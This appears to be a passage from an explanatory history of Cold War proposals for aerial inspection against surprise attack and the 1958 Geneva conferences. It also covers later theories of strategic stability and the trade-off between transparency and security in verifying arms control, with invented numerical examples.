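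The Soviet position changed in November 1956, two weeks after Soviet tanks entered Budapest to put down the Hungarian revolt. Bulganin sent Eisenhower a letter about the fighting in Egypt and enclosed a declaration on disarmament. His government would now consider aerial photography in Europe up to 800 kilometres (about 500 miles) on either side of the line between the two alliances. That band, roughly from Paris to a little beyond Warsaw, would have covered most of the armies facing each other in Germany but only the western edge of the Soviet Union.

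When the Disarmament Subcommittee met in London in 1957, its members therefore argued more about where to allow inspection flights than whether to allow them. The table lists the main proposals, including the Arctic zone proposed in 1958.

| Date | Proposed by | Zone in Europe | Zone elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April 1957 | United States | From 5° to 30° east, north of 45° north, narrowing to a point at the North Pole | Alaska and part of the Soviet Far East |
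| 30 April 1957 | Soviet Union | The American zone moved west and south, stopping at 54° north | 7,129,000 sq km of the Soviet Union and 7,063,000 sq km of the United States |
| 2 August 1957 | Four Western powers | From 10° west to 60° east, north of 40° north, or a smaller zone that included some Soviet territory | All of the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, or only the land north of the Arctic Circle |
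| 28 April 1958 | United States | None | The land north of the Arctic Circle, with most of Alaska and the north-eastern end of Siberia |

The American zone of April 1957 stretched from about Amsterdam to just short of Leningrad and Kiev. The border between the two German states ran near 11° east, so the zone extended about 6 degrees west of it and 19 degrees east. The Soviet delegates correctly complained that it covered much more of their alliance than of NATO. But the Americans did not want a zone centred on the German border, because that would have meant treating the division of Germany as permanent. In *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation*, Stassen (1957) told his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, that the European zone in the Soviet plan would have to move east and north.

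The inspection zone that the Soviet Union proposed in the Far East and North America looked fair because its two parts differed in size by less than 1 per cent, but Stassen pointed out that it would open 77 per cent of the United States to inspection and only 32 per cent of the Soviet Union. The American part contained nuclear test sites, a major atomic plant and many large air bases, while the Soviet part was less developed and had fewer troops.

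He suggested that a fair zone would have similar areas on both sides, similar percentages of national territory, and installations of comparable importance. The United States and the Soviet Union could not meet both of the first two conditions by themselves, because the Soviet Union was more than twice as large. Adding Canada would nearly have solved this, since the United States and Canada together had more than four-fifths of the Soviet area. Comparing the installations was harder, because no formula could settle how many Siberian airfields were worth one atomic plant in the American West.

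In May Dulles said publicly that the United States wanted a substantial inspection zone "wherever we can get it quickly", and suggested the Arctic. The Western offer of 2 August therefore gave the Soviet Union a choice between opening its whole territory and opening the far north. If it chose the far north, the Western powers insisted that it accept a European zone as well.

In its reply of 27 August, Moscow attacked both versions. It said the Americans wanted aerial surveys to locate the most important Soviet industrial and communications centres and prepare for war, while flights over barren stretches of the Arctic would reveal nothing useful for disarmament or for preventing an attack. Despite the harsh language, Moscow had identified a real difficulty with any zone. Inspection would expose any important bases inside it, but there was little reason to inspect a zone without them.

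Stassen tried once more after the London talks failed. He proposed a European zone from about 3° to 28° east, which the United States could offer separately from a ban on nuclear tests, according to minutes published by ICAAD, a human rights organisation that hosts American nuclear records. He said the zone was larger than the minimum that NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, considered essential. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, an official guide to the records, the US government still had no new position on 27 March 1958, when the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons.

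### The Arctic zone and the Soviet veto

In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the Security Council that nuclear-armed American bombers had repeatedly flown across the Arctic towards its territory. It said the bombers took off whenever the Distant Early Warning line, a chain of American and Canadian radar stations in the far north, gave an alarm. The Soviet delegate asked the Council to tell the United States to stop the flights, then withdrew the request in protest at how the meeting was run.

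The United States answered by proposing an inspection zone covering all American, Canadian, Danish, Norwegian and Soviet territory north of the Arctic Circle. The zone would also include the land north of 50° north between 160° east and 140° west, on both sides of the Bering Strait. The governments would begin with technical talks on how to run the system. Dag Hammarskjöld, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, took the unusual step of speaking in favour. On 2 May ten of the Council's eleven members voted for the resolution, but the Soviet Union vetoed it.

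The veto fitted badly with the complaint, because Soviet observers in Alaska and northern Canada could have told Moscow whether American bombers were really on their way. They could not have seen the bombers leave, though, because most of the bases were much further south. Eisenhower himself had doubts about the plan. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that some months later he told his advisers he questioned the significance of the far north, which he regarded as "simply an area of passage".

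John Diefenbaker, the Canadian prime minister, offered Khrushchev inspection of any part of Canada in return for a comparable concession. Khrushchev did not answer directly but reminded him of the Soviet offer of a zone in Europe.

### What the American experts expected

Boulden credits Eisenhower with suggesting a conference of experts on surprise attack. Dulles (1958), in *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Killian*, called it a Soviet proposal of 2 July. Both governments had some claim to the idea, since the United States had already called for technical talks on the Arctic. Dulles asked Killian, by then Eisenhower's science adviser, to look into the technical side.

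After two days of discussion with other scientists, Killian reported in *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles* that the problem of surprise attack was "wholly different in kind and in magnitude" from detecting nuclear tests. The main reason was the ballistic missile. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental one in August 1957, and the size of its satellites showed that such missiles could carry hydrogen bombs.

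A jet bomber flying at 500 miles an hour needs ten hours to cover 5,000 miles. Radar could detect it a few hours before it arrived, and inspectors who saw it preparing to leave could add many more hours of warning. An intercontinental missile covers the same distance in about half an hour. Killian concluded that unlimited aerial surveillance alone, even with any scientific device added, could give no more than 30 minutes' warning of intercontinental missiles and 15 minutes' warning of intermediate-range ones, their full flight time. The Soviet Union could also launch intercontinental missiles from anywhere in its territory, so inspecting a zone would not substantially reduce the threat.

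To give a longer warning, inspectors would have to see the launch preparations. As with bombers, photographs of fuelling would usually arrive too late, so an observer would have to live at the launch site.

An inspector could see that missiles were being fuelled but not whether the government intended to attack. It might be fuelling them because it feared an attack, and Killian wrote that such observations could at best show "a state of heightened readiness". He thought a reliable warning system might be impossible without agreed limits on the number or deployment of weapons. With such limits, inspectors could at least recognise a violation.

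The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) reached similar conclusions on 15 August. Its chairman was George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist, and its members included Richard Bissell, who ran the U-2 programme, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force. The group relied partly on a panel of scientists, which judged that any amount of observation had some value but that even unlimited inspection would not be decisive against a massive attack. Inspection would be more useful for preventing an accidental war, for example by helping a government judge whether a single unexplained nuclear explosion was the start of an attack.

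The group also considered limits on forces:

- An agreement on bombers alone would put the United States at a disadvantage and leave the missile threat untouched.
- Rules that made missiles slower to launch would be very complicated to monitor, and would favour a country that secretly broke them.
- Limits on the number of missiles looked more promising, because they would make an attack less profitable. But inspectors would need unrestricted access on the ground and from the air.

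The group thought that making a surprise attack as unrewarding as possible should matter more than lengthening the warning. This also meant making each side's retaliatory forces harder to destroy, whatever the two governments agreed.

Submarines were a worse problem, which the panel had not had time to study. Aerial photographs could show submarines in port but not under water. An observer at a naval base could record when a submarine left, but after a few days it might be thousands of miles away, and missiles fired from near an enemy coast would arrive in minutes. A system that tracked every submarine at sea would also give an enemy the locations needed to sink them. The United States did not send its first submarine with Polaris missiles on patrol until 1960, but the panel expected that no agreed inspection could begin much before then.

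### The Joint Chiefs limit the agenda

The working group had told the government that talks covering only inspection were unlikely to deal effectively with surprise attack. The State Department agreed, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not. Minshull (1958), one of Killian's staff, explains in his account of the dispute, *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian*, that the Chiefs regarded limits on the size, position or readiness of forces as disarmament, and so outside the scope of the conference.

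Officers gave Minshull other reasons in private. They said the United States relied on a few very powerful types of weapon to offset a more varied Soviet threat, so controls on bombers and missiles would hurt it more than the Soviet Union. The officers also feared that technical talks would lead to commitments. Earlier that summer, other experts had met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. Officials had assured the military that the talks were only technical, but their success had helped push the United States into suspending tests before any inspection system existed.

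Minshull complained that the Chiefs wanted to ignore the government's stated aim of regulating armaments and recognise only the intelligence value of inspecting the Soviet Union. The complaint gives some support to the Soviet suspicion that the American military wanted inspection in order to gather intelligence.

Officials from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the White House met in October to settle the delegation's instructions, as the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records. The Chiefs got most of what they wanted. William Foster, who led the delegation, later told Dulles that his instructions had restricted him to a "narrow technical-military basis", according to the State Department. The government was therefore sending experts to discuss inspection without arms limits less than three months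 after its own working group had said that inspection alone would not be enough.

CIA's *Probable Soviet Positions at a Technical Conference* (1958) forecast on 9 September that the Soviet delegation would tie every safeguard to cuts in forces, a nuclear ban and the closing of American bases. It expected the delegation to offer its European zone again and concentrate on railway junctions, ports and main roads. The paper noted that Soviet statements on airfields were inconsistent. In October 1957 Khrushchev had said it was useless to "create control posts to watch obsolete aircraft", yet later proposals put off inspecting airfields until a late stage of disarmament, as though these were especially sensitive.

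### A conference without an agenda

The conference opened in Geneva on 10 November 1958, with five countries from each alliance. The United States, Britain, France, Canada and Italy faced the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Albania. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet First Deputy Foreign Minister, led a team of two civilians and three generals. The Americans brought scientists, including Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer from MIT.

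Kuznetsov's opening speech confirmed the CIA's forecast. He said that reliable measures against surprise attack were possible only if states banned nuclear weapons and destroyed their stocks, abolished foreign bases and reduced their conventional forces. Foster kept to technical matters and spoke of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack, while Kuznetsov spoke of "preventing" it. This account comes from Soviet broadcasts collected with TASS's *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958), which are hostile to Foster but describe his instructions accurately. The Soviet note itself said that considering surprise attack without steps towards disarmament was useless.

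The Western delegations submitted papers anyway. Boulden describes one on long-range bombers, in which inspectors would survey a whole country from the air and observers on the ground would watch its military airfields. This was close to the 1955 plan. The American draft agenda also included acoustic and infra-red detectors, which pick up the sound or heat of a rocket. They can detect a launch only after it has happened, so they can't give more warning than the missile's flight time.

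The Americans had the most trouble with the paper on missiles. Their specialists described the work in a memorandum of 15 December, included in the CIA's *Participation in Geneva Surprise Attack Discussions* (1959). They did not meet their allied colleagues as a group until 25 November, and none of those colleagues had worked directly on missiles. The Americans could not share everything they knew with the allies, so they took technical details from the magazine *Aviation Week*.

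The specialists listed three unsolved problems. Nobody had shown that an inspector's warning could travel quickly and reliably enough from a launch site. Nobody knew how well aerial search would find different kinds of site. American intelligence did not know whether the Soviet Union would use fixed or mobile launchers, which would need different inspection systems. The specialists wanted practical trials before the United States said again that early warning of missiles was technically feasible. They added that if communications proved inadequate, limits on missiles "may be the only answer".

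The Eastern delegations offered aerial and ground inspection in Europe and a nuclear-free zone in the centre of the continent. They also proposed aerial inspection of eastern Siberia and the western half of the United States, and of Iran, Japan and Okinawa. Each country would photograph its own territory with representatives of the other side on board, and a joint centre would study the film. Boulden calls these proposals far more detailed than earlier Soviet ones, but narrow in approach. Foster thought the European measures obviously inadequate.

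The two sides might have met halfway by discussing limits on long-range missiles, which Kistiakowsky's group had thought promising, but neither would do so. Foster's instructions ruled out any limits, and the Soviet delegates told the Americans that long-range missiles were a special area not open to discussion. The Soviet government was probably reluctant to expose a lead it believed it had, or wanted others to believe it had.

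The experts never settled what to discuss. They adjourned on 18 December without an agreed report, and the conference never met again. According to The Press' *Conference at Geneva* (1958), a New Zealand newspaper report, the Eastern side proposed to resume on 5 January but the Western side would not fix a date. Kuznetsov accused the West of turning the conference "into a means of preparing a surprise attack" by seeking control posts that would gather military information.

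Foster denied that the meeting had been futile. He told Dulles in January that it had united the five Western delegations, given the Americans a better understanding of inspection and revealed something of Soviet military thinking. The Soviet experts seemed to believe, for example, that ground forces would have to gather before any major surprise attack. Two retired American generals at the meeting doubted that Soviet leaders really thought this, and suspected it was an excuse for not inspecting missiles. Foster also reported a consensus among the participants that resuming talks on the same narrow basis would be useless.

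### Kistiakowsky's second thoughts

After the conference, Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that he had become more and more worried as it went on. The Americans had publicly submitted papers asserting the value of inspection against surprise attack, but he had privately come to fear that inspection would reveal the location, readiness and protection of American striking forces. If the system then failed to give warning, it would have given the Soviet Union a large net advantage. The danger was greatest with ballistic missiles and supersonic aircraft, because they left so little time to act on a warning.

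This was only a partial reversal. In August his group had already said that inspection alone offered little protection, but it had also found strong indications that the United States might gain more than the Soviet Union if each had access to the other's territory. Kistiakowsky now thought the United States might lose more than it gained, which was roughly what Khrushchev had feared for the Soviet Union in 1955.

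Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that the delegation's scientists and military men had concluded that "the only fruitful approach" was to combine inspection with limits on arms. An agreement might restrict the number of aircraft in the air at once, the total number of missiles, or the number of submarines within range of their targets. Inspectors would have ample time to check that forces had been cut to the agreed levels, and the country's safety would not depend on a last-minute warning. Kistiakowsky wanted inspection and limits together, so the State Department's later summary overstates his position when it describes him as preferring nuclear disarmament to inspection.

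Limits on missiles make slower inspection useful, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country secretly builds 20 missile sites beyond its quota, hidden among 1,000 possible locations. Inspectors visit 50 randomly chosen locations each year and recognise any missile site they reach. They have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the extra sites in the first year and about an 87 per cent chance within two. That may be soon enough if building enough missiles for a successful attack takes several years, but the same inspectors could give almost no warning of a launch later the same day.

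The example doesn't work for submarines at sea, which have no fixed sites to visit. Kistiakowsky said nobody had seen a way to monitor missile-launching submarines. He had suggested limiting how many were on station, but a limit on their total number would be easier to check, since inspectors could count them in shipyards and ports.

Eisenhower accepted much of this. He said he had never been firmly committed to inspection against surprise attack, apart from his proposal in 1955, when aircraft were the means of delivery. But he did not give up on aerial inspection. It could still show the location and readiness of large forces, and he thought an attacker would have to prepare troops to occupy the devastated country. He also hoped that a working inspection system for nuclear tests might lead to another.

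The President's Science Advisory Committee later set out the delegation's concerns in a memorandum, which Killian sent to the State Department with *Letter From Killian to Herter*. The committee warned that comprehensive inspection seemed to need tens of thousands of people, and suggested random sampling instead. It also warned that false alarms could increase the tension that inspection was supposed to reduce. The committee wanted to find out whether inspection without limits was as disadvantageous to the Soviet Union as its delegates had implied. If so, the United States would have to decide whether continuing to propose it had any political benefit.

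### Why the experts on nuclear tests had agreed

The earlier conference on nuclear tests, held in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 with many of the same governments, began with a similar dispute. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account written for American intelligence officers, the Soviet delegates spent the first two days trying to make the West agree that testing would stop if the experts succeeded. The Western delegates insisted on discussing only detection. After asking for a day's delay, the Soviets gave way, which they did not do in November.

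The experts agreed that sound waves, radioactive debris, earth tremors and radio signals could reveal a nuclear explosion. Underground tests were the hardest to detect because they resemble earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it in some directions and pulls it in others. To tell the two apart, the experts wanted at least five well-placed stations to receive a clear signal of the first movement.

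The number of stations therefore depended on the size of the explosion. For one kiloton, equal to a thousand tons of TNT, the Western experts first wanted about 650 stations and the Soviets 100. The West then suggested designing the system for five kilotons. For that size, the West estimated 160 to 170 stations and the Soviets 130. Just before the end, the Soviets accepted the Western figure, which meant 15 to 20 posts inside the Soviet Union, each with at least 30 people. The system would identify about 90 per cent of earth tremors equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, perhaps 20 to 100 a year, and the Soviets accepted these visits in principle too.

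The test-ban experts could bargain in this way because the event to be banned, a nuclear explosion, has measurable physical effects. When delegates disagreed in July about how far a sound wave travels, they settled the matter with records of more than 200 earlier measurements. The experts on surprise attack had no forbidden event to measure. A missile might be fuelled for an attack, an exercise or a precaution, and observers could not tell which, however many of them there were.

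The test inspectors also had more time. Aircraft could collect radioactive debris two to five days after an explosion, and ground stations could do so for up to 20 days. The delay would not weaken this evidence, whereas evidence of a missile attack would be worthless after half an hour.

Detecting tests also exposed fewer secrets. The CIA paper of September observed that the test talks had involved no disclosure of military information, and that limits on nuclear weapons were an old Soviet aim. A seismic station does not reveal where bomber bases are. The Soviet delegates were much more nervous about aircraft and held out for weeks before agreeing to flights over a country's own territory to collect debris. Even then, the country would use its own aircraft, on routes fixed in advance, with foreign observers on board. Such flights could sample a drifting cloud, but fixed routes would have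 made aerial photography much less useful because a camera records only what lies below the aircraft.

Most importantly, a test ban was itself a limit on arms. The Western experts could keep disarmament off the agenda in July because the system they were designing would enforce a disarmament measure that Moscow wanted. When the West again insisted on excluding disarmament in November, it was offering the Soviet Union only inspection.

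This makes it hard to say how much of the difference came from having a clear prohibition and how much from Soviet enthusiasm for a test ban. Moscow had already stopped testing in March and stood to gain from an agreed report. The prohibition was probably necessary for the agreement on tests. A clear limit on missiles would have given the November experts a better question, but it would not have been enough for an agreement, because the Soviet Union would still have had to let inspectors search its whole territory.

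An agreed report did not guarantee a treaty either. American underground explosions in the autumn of 1958 showed that the experts had been too optimistic. According to the State Department's summary, the confidence they had expected at five kilotons was possible only at 20 or more. The negotiators drafting the treaty were also quarrelling over a Soviet demand for a veto on inspections. But in January 1959 Philip Farley, a State Department official who had served on Kistiakowsky's group, told Dulles's advisers that the new figures had changed only an estimate. The rule that inspectors must visit the site of any tremor the instruments could not identify still stood, but they would have to make more visits.

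## When does seeing a rival's forces make war less likely?

Eisenhower had assumed that two countries able to watch each other's forces would both be safer. While diplomats argued over inspection zones, a small group of American analysts tried to work out when this was true. Several worked at or with the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that advised the Air Force. They cared less about how many weapons each side had than about strategic stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. From about 1958 they treated it as a goal in its own right.

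### Bombers that might not survive

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence depended on what would be left after a first strike, because an attacker would aim first at the bombers that could strike back. This challenged the widespread belief that deterrence followed automatically once both sides had nuclear forces. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's 1959 introduction to the article, Wohlstetter advised the American delegation at the Geneva conference on surprise attack.

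In a footnote to *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), the economist Daniel Ellsberg credits his RAND colleague Wohlstetter with the point that American forces might be too vulnerable to deter a surprise attack. The forces that survived might do less damage to the Soviet Union than it had suffered in earlier wars.

Counting bombers was therefore a poor way to judge a country's safety. Two hundred bombers that were safe from attack could be worth as much as 2,000 that each had only a 10 per cent chance of surviving. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) discussed remedies that the United States could adopt without Soviet consent, such as spreading out the crowded B-47 bombers, keeping some aircraft in the air and putting missiles in hardened shelters.

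### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling (1958), an economist at Harvard, asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two governments with vulnerable forces might increase each other's fear until one attacked, even though both wanted peace. For example, a householder with a gun might go downstairs at night and meet an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

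Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), found that the fear does not always grow in this way. In his first model, each player has some known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. With the payoffs he chose, both players wait as long as each chance is below 50 per cent. They know that waiting is still the best choice for both, so neither has to worry about the other's fears. If one player's chance rises even slightly above 50 per cent, both attack.

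Fear of a surprise attack grows when governments depend on imperfect warning systems. A radar operator can mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft, or the reverse. Making the system more sensitive reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. A frightened government will accept more false alarms, which raises the chance that it will attack by mistake and gives its rival good reason to be frightened too. Schelling concluded that a rich country might benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

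### A worked example

An invented example shows how the vulnerability of forces affects whether a country attacks. Suppose its losses are 0 in peace, 20 if it strikes first, 100 if it is struck first and 60 if both sides attack at once. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is about to attack.

If the country waits, its average loss is 100*p*. If it strikes, it loses 60 when the rival is also attacking and 20 when the rival is not, for an average of 60*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or 20 + 40*p*. The two averages are equal when *p* is 1/3. A government that thinks an attack is more likely than this will prefer to strike, even though it would much rather have peace.

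Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". His version had no separate loss for simultaneous attack. If striking led to a loss of 20 whatever the rival did, the threshold in this example would be only 1/5.

| | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck | Cost of simultaneous attack | Threshold for striking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forces | 20 | 100 | 60 | 1/3 |
| Both sides protect their forces | 50 | 70 | 60 | 5/6 |
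| Inspection reveals the rival's targets | 5 | 100 | 60 | 1/9 |

In the second row, a first strike leaves the rival with many weapons, so the attacker suffers heavy retaliation. Being struck first is also less disastrous, because more of the victim's forces survive. A government would prefer to strike first only if it were almost certain of being attacked. In the third row, inspectors have found the rival's bases and a first strike could destroy nearly all of its weapons, so even a small fear of attack would make a government prefer to strike first.

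Inspection can make a government less afraid of attack and still make war more likely. Suppose a government puts the chance of attack at 25 per cent. With the original forces it waits, because it would strike first only if that chance were above 33 per cent. Inspectors then report that the rival's airfields look quiet, and the government lowers its estimate to 15 per cent. But if the reports also lower its threshold for striking to 11 per cent, it will prefer to strike.

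Inspection may also raise the threshold by giving warning. An attacker that expects inspectors to notice its preparations must also expect the victim to move its bombers to safety and retaliate. The attacker's loss from striking first might then rise from 20 towards 50. Whether inspection helps therefore depends on how much useful warning it gives compared with how many targets it reveals.

A crisis also lowers the threshold for striking, because waiting brings a loss. A government that expects to lose 10 by waiting, perhaps because an ally is collapsing, would strike at a chance of 1/5 instead of 1/3.

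Adding weapons can have the same effect. Ellsberg considered placing unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. Soviet forces could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, so the missiles would add little to Soviet losses if the Soviet Union struck first, but they would make an American first strike much worse for it. If Soviet losses rose from 20 to 22 when striking first and from 100 to 140 when being struck, the Soviet threshold would fall from 33 per cent to about 22 per cent.

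### Arms control without disarmament

Schelling saw Open Skies as a break with the older idea of disarmament. The people who proposed it assumed that weapons were not provocative as long as a country was plainly holding them in reserve. They also saw that a country with no plans to attack should want its enemy to know that. Measures against surprise attack protected weapons more directly than people, because they were meant to preserve each side's ability to retaliate.

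This reasoning led to some conclusions that supporters of disarmament found strange. Schelling thought Americans should perhaps welcome Soviet missile submarines that nobody could find, because a government whose missiles were safe would have less reason to fire them early. He also argued that small missile forces could be less stable than large ones. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one:

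- If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs about 200.
- If it has 400, the attacker needs about 800.
- If it has 800, the attacker needs about 2,400.

A government that cheated on a high limit would therefore have to hide far more missiles to gain a decisive advantage than under a low one. Schelling admitted that the example was too simple to justify an arms race. But it shows that equal reductions can make a first strike easier, and it fits the older worry that a few hidden bombs would matter most in a disarmed world.

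Schelling (1960) wrote in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, published in the *Daedalus* issue on arms control, that the attention to surprise attack had done much to change thinking about arms control. He argued that reciprocal measures were compatible with a national military policy and could even improve a country's military position. An agreement might call for more weapons, fewer weapons or different ones.

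In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued more generally that potential enemies should cooperate to make war less likely, less destructive if it came and less expensive to prepare for. Daley writes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that they described arms control as an enlargement of military strategy. On this view, a government could negotiate seriously with its rival without planning to disarm.

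By 1960 Schelling no longer thought that photographs alone would prevent a surprise attack. Missiles left too little time, as Kistiakowsky had also concluded, and inspection might expose temporary weaknesses. A hurricane had once disabled a very large share of America's B-36 bombers. Knowing that such things could happen would be of little use to an enemy, but an enemy with inspectors at the bases would know exactly when to attack.

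Warning could also put pressure on a government to attack. It might respond to the warning by sending many of its bombers into the air, but they would have to land when fuel ran low and the crews grew tired. If the enemy waited, the government might feel that it had to attack before the bombers landed. Schelling thought it would need a plan for negotiating some quick, temporary restraint while its forces were still on alert.

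He thought inspection was more promising in crises that neither side wanted. Gromyko, by then the Soviet foreign minister, had warned that meteors on a radar screen might lead one country to launch its bombers and the other to launch its own in response. Both governments would want to prove that they were not attacking, and inspectors already in place could help them do so, even if the inspection system was poor at catching a determined liar.

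### Criticism of stability as a goal

Some critics wanted the United States to protect its allies by threatening to strike first. They argued that if both countries could retaliate after any attack, the Soviet Union might not believe such a threat and might feel freer to act in Europe or Asia. Schelling replied that the United States could still punish Soviet aggression, and that even a limited war could grow into a larger one. Some threat would therefore remain, but he conceded that stability between two nuclear powers can weaken the protection they offer to others.

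Supporters of disarmament had a deeper objection, that a stable balance leaves each country able to kill much of the other's population. Schelling openly compared this to an exchange of hostages. He also doubted that protecting nuclear forces could be a first step towards abolishing them. If the balance failed, the weapons that had kept it stable would be aimed at cities.

The calculations also depend on numbers that nobody can observe, such as how likely a government thinks an attack is and how it would compare 20 million deaths with 60 million. Ellsberg admitted that the effects of military decisions on these numbers were uncertain and controversial, and he offered his method as a way of asking useful questions. It is most reliable for comparing two arrangements of the same forces, and much less reliable for estimating the chance of war.

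### Why rivals so rarely agree to inspection

Schelling had noticed that inspection could expose the forces it was supposed to make safe. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a general theory on this problem, which they call the transparency–security trade-off. They ask why two countries seldom limit their weapons equally, when doing so could keep the same military balance for less money. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because each country could let the other inspect its forces.

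Inspectors learn more about a country than whether it is cheating. For an agreement to work, monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 2 a year and has a 20 per cent chance of success in that year. Success would be worth 40, so cheating has an expected value of 0.2 × 40 − 2, or 6. A country caught cheating loses the benefits of the agreement, which are worth 10, so the chance of exposure must be at least 60 per cent to deter it. The rival always learns of a programme that succeeds, which accounts for 20 of those 60 percentage points. Monitors must therefore detect cheating in at least half of the 80 per cent of cases where the programme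 does not succeed that year.

Suppose the country can safely admit only enough inspectors to detect 40 per cent of those cases. No agreement is then possible, even though both sides would benefit from one. If it could safely admit enough to detect 70 per cent, any detection rate from 50 to 70 per cent would work.

Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspection revealed only cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected country could allow more access until cheating became unattractive. Some agreements avoid the trade-off because each side can watch the other by its own means, without asking for access.

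### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that concealed the programmes also protected him personally. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Giving inspectors full access would have reassured Washington about the weapons, but it might also have helped Saddam's enemies kill him.

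In 1922 and 1930, the naval powers agreed to limit large warships without any inspection. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. Aircraft and armies were harder to limit, because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and conscripts could return to service quickly. Inspectors could have helped, but Britain did not want France to discover how few military supplies Britain had, and one minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard".

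Coe and Vaynman find the same concern in almost every Cold War negotiation. According to a 1951 CIA report, freer inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but also expose more American secrets. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, while the first strategic arms agreement succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which let each side count fixed missile launchers without inspectors.

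Satellites could not reliably track the smaller, mobile missiles that the two countries banned in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States first asked for inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. Negotiators settled on narrower access. At one Soviet factory, for example, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of missiles that were still allowed. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that military secrecy did more to hide bureaucratic incompetence than to protect military strength.

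The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, adjusted for inflation. That makes the cases important, but some of this spending would have continued even if inspection had carried no risk, so the trade-off did not cause all of it.

Critics can point to other causes. James Cameron stresses American beliefs about nuclear superiority, and John Maurer finds that the United States preferred to limit weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Coe and Vaynman discuss both and reply that even a government seeking superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. This reply is weak if the government expects to win the arms race or exhaust its rival, because the expense is then part of the strategy.

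Daley also draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that politicians decide how much doubt is acceptable in monitoring. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Technical evidence could narrow the range, but it could not show that seven was enough and three was not. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents have this power only because safe inspection leaves real doubts. But the INF Treaty suggests that the causation can also run the other way, since governments that want an agreement may accept a risk they once rejected.

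### Technologies that are hard to inspect

The trade-off is worse for some weapons than for others. For technologies with both civilian and military uses, *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that its severity depends on how easily an observer can distinguish the military version and how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the military version is hard to distinguish, and close access reveals more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

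| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement, as with long-range missiles from the 1970s | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspection, as with warships and aircraft |
| **Military version hard to distinguish** | Inspectors need close access, but states can often tolerate it, as with nuclear materials | A "dead zone" where inspection reveals either too little or too much, as with drones and cyber weapons |

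Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 technologies. Some changed category over time, which produced 29 cases. They placed five of these cases in the dead zone and found only one agreement there. That agreement, the ban on biological weapons, has serious verification problems. They expect artificial intelligence to fall in the dead zone too.

Space technology changed categories as it developed. Early satellites had few uses, and American analysts could usually tell what Soviet ones were for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also damage it. When the two countries discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, and the United States refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to verify a ban could create "an unacceptable risk".

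Their scheme has limits that they partly acknowledge. They consider the effect of technology with everything else equal, so they do not claim that it decides whether states agree. Sixteen of their 29 cases fall in one category, which covers technologies as different as machine guns and submarines, and only two fall in the most promising category. They also explain the success of missile limits in the 1970s differently from Coe and Vaynman. They argue that limits succeeded because military missiles had come to look different from civilian space rockets, which happened independently of better satellites. The two changes came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

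### What the theories explain about 1955

Aerial inspection could warn of an attack but also reveal targets, and that tradeoff was better in 1955 than it would be three years later. A day's warning of a bomber attack could have saved many American aircraft and made a Soviet first strike riskier. Against missiles, aerial photographs would still have revealed targets but given almost no useful warning.

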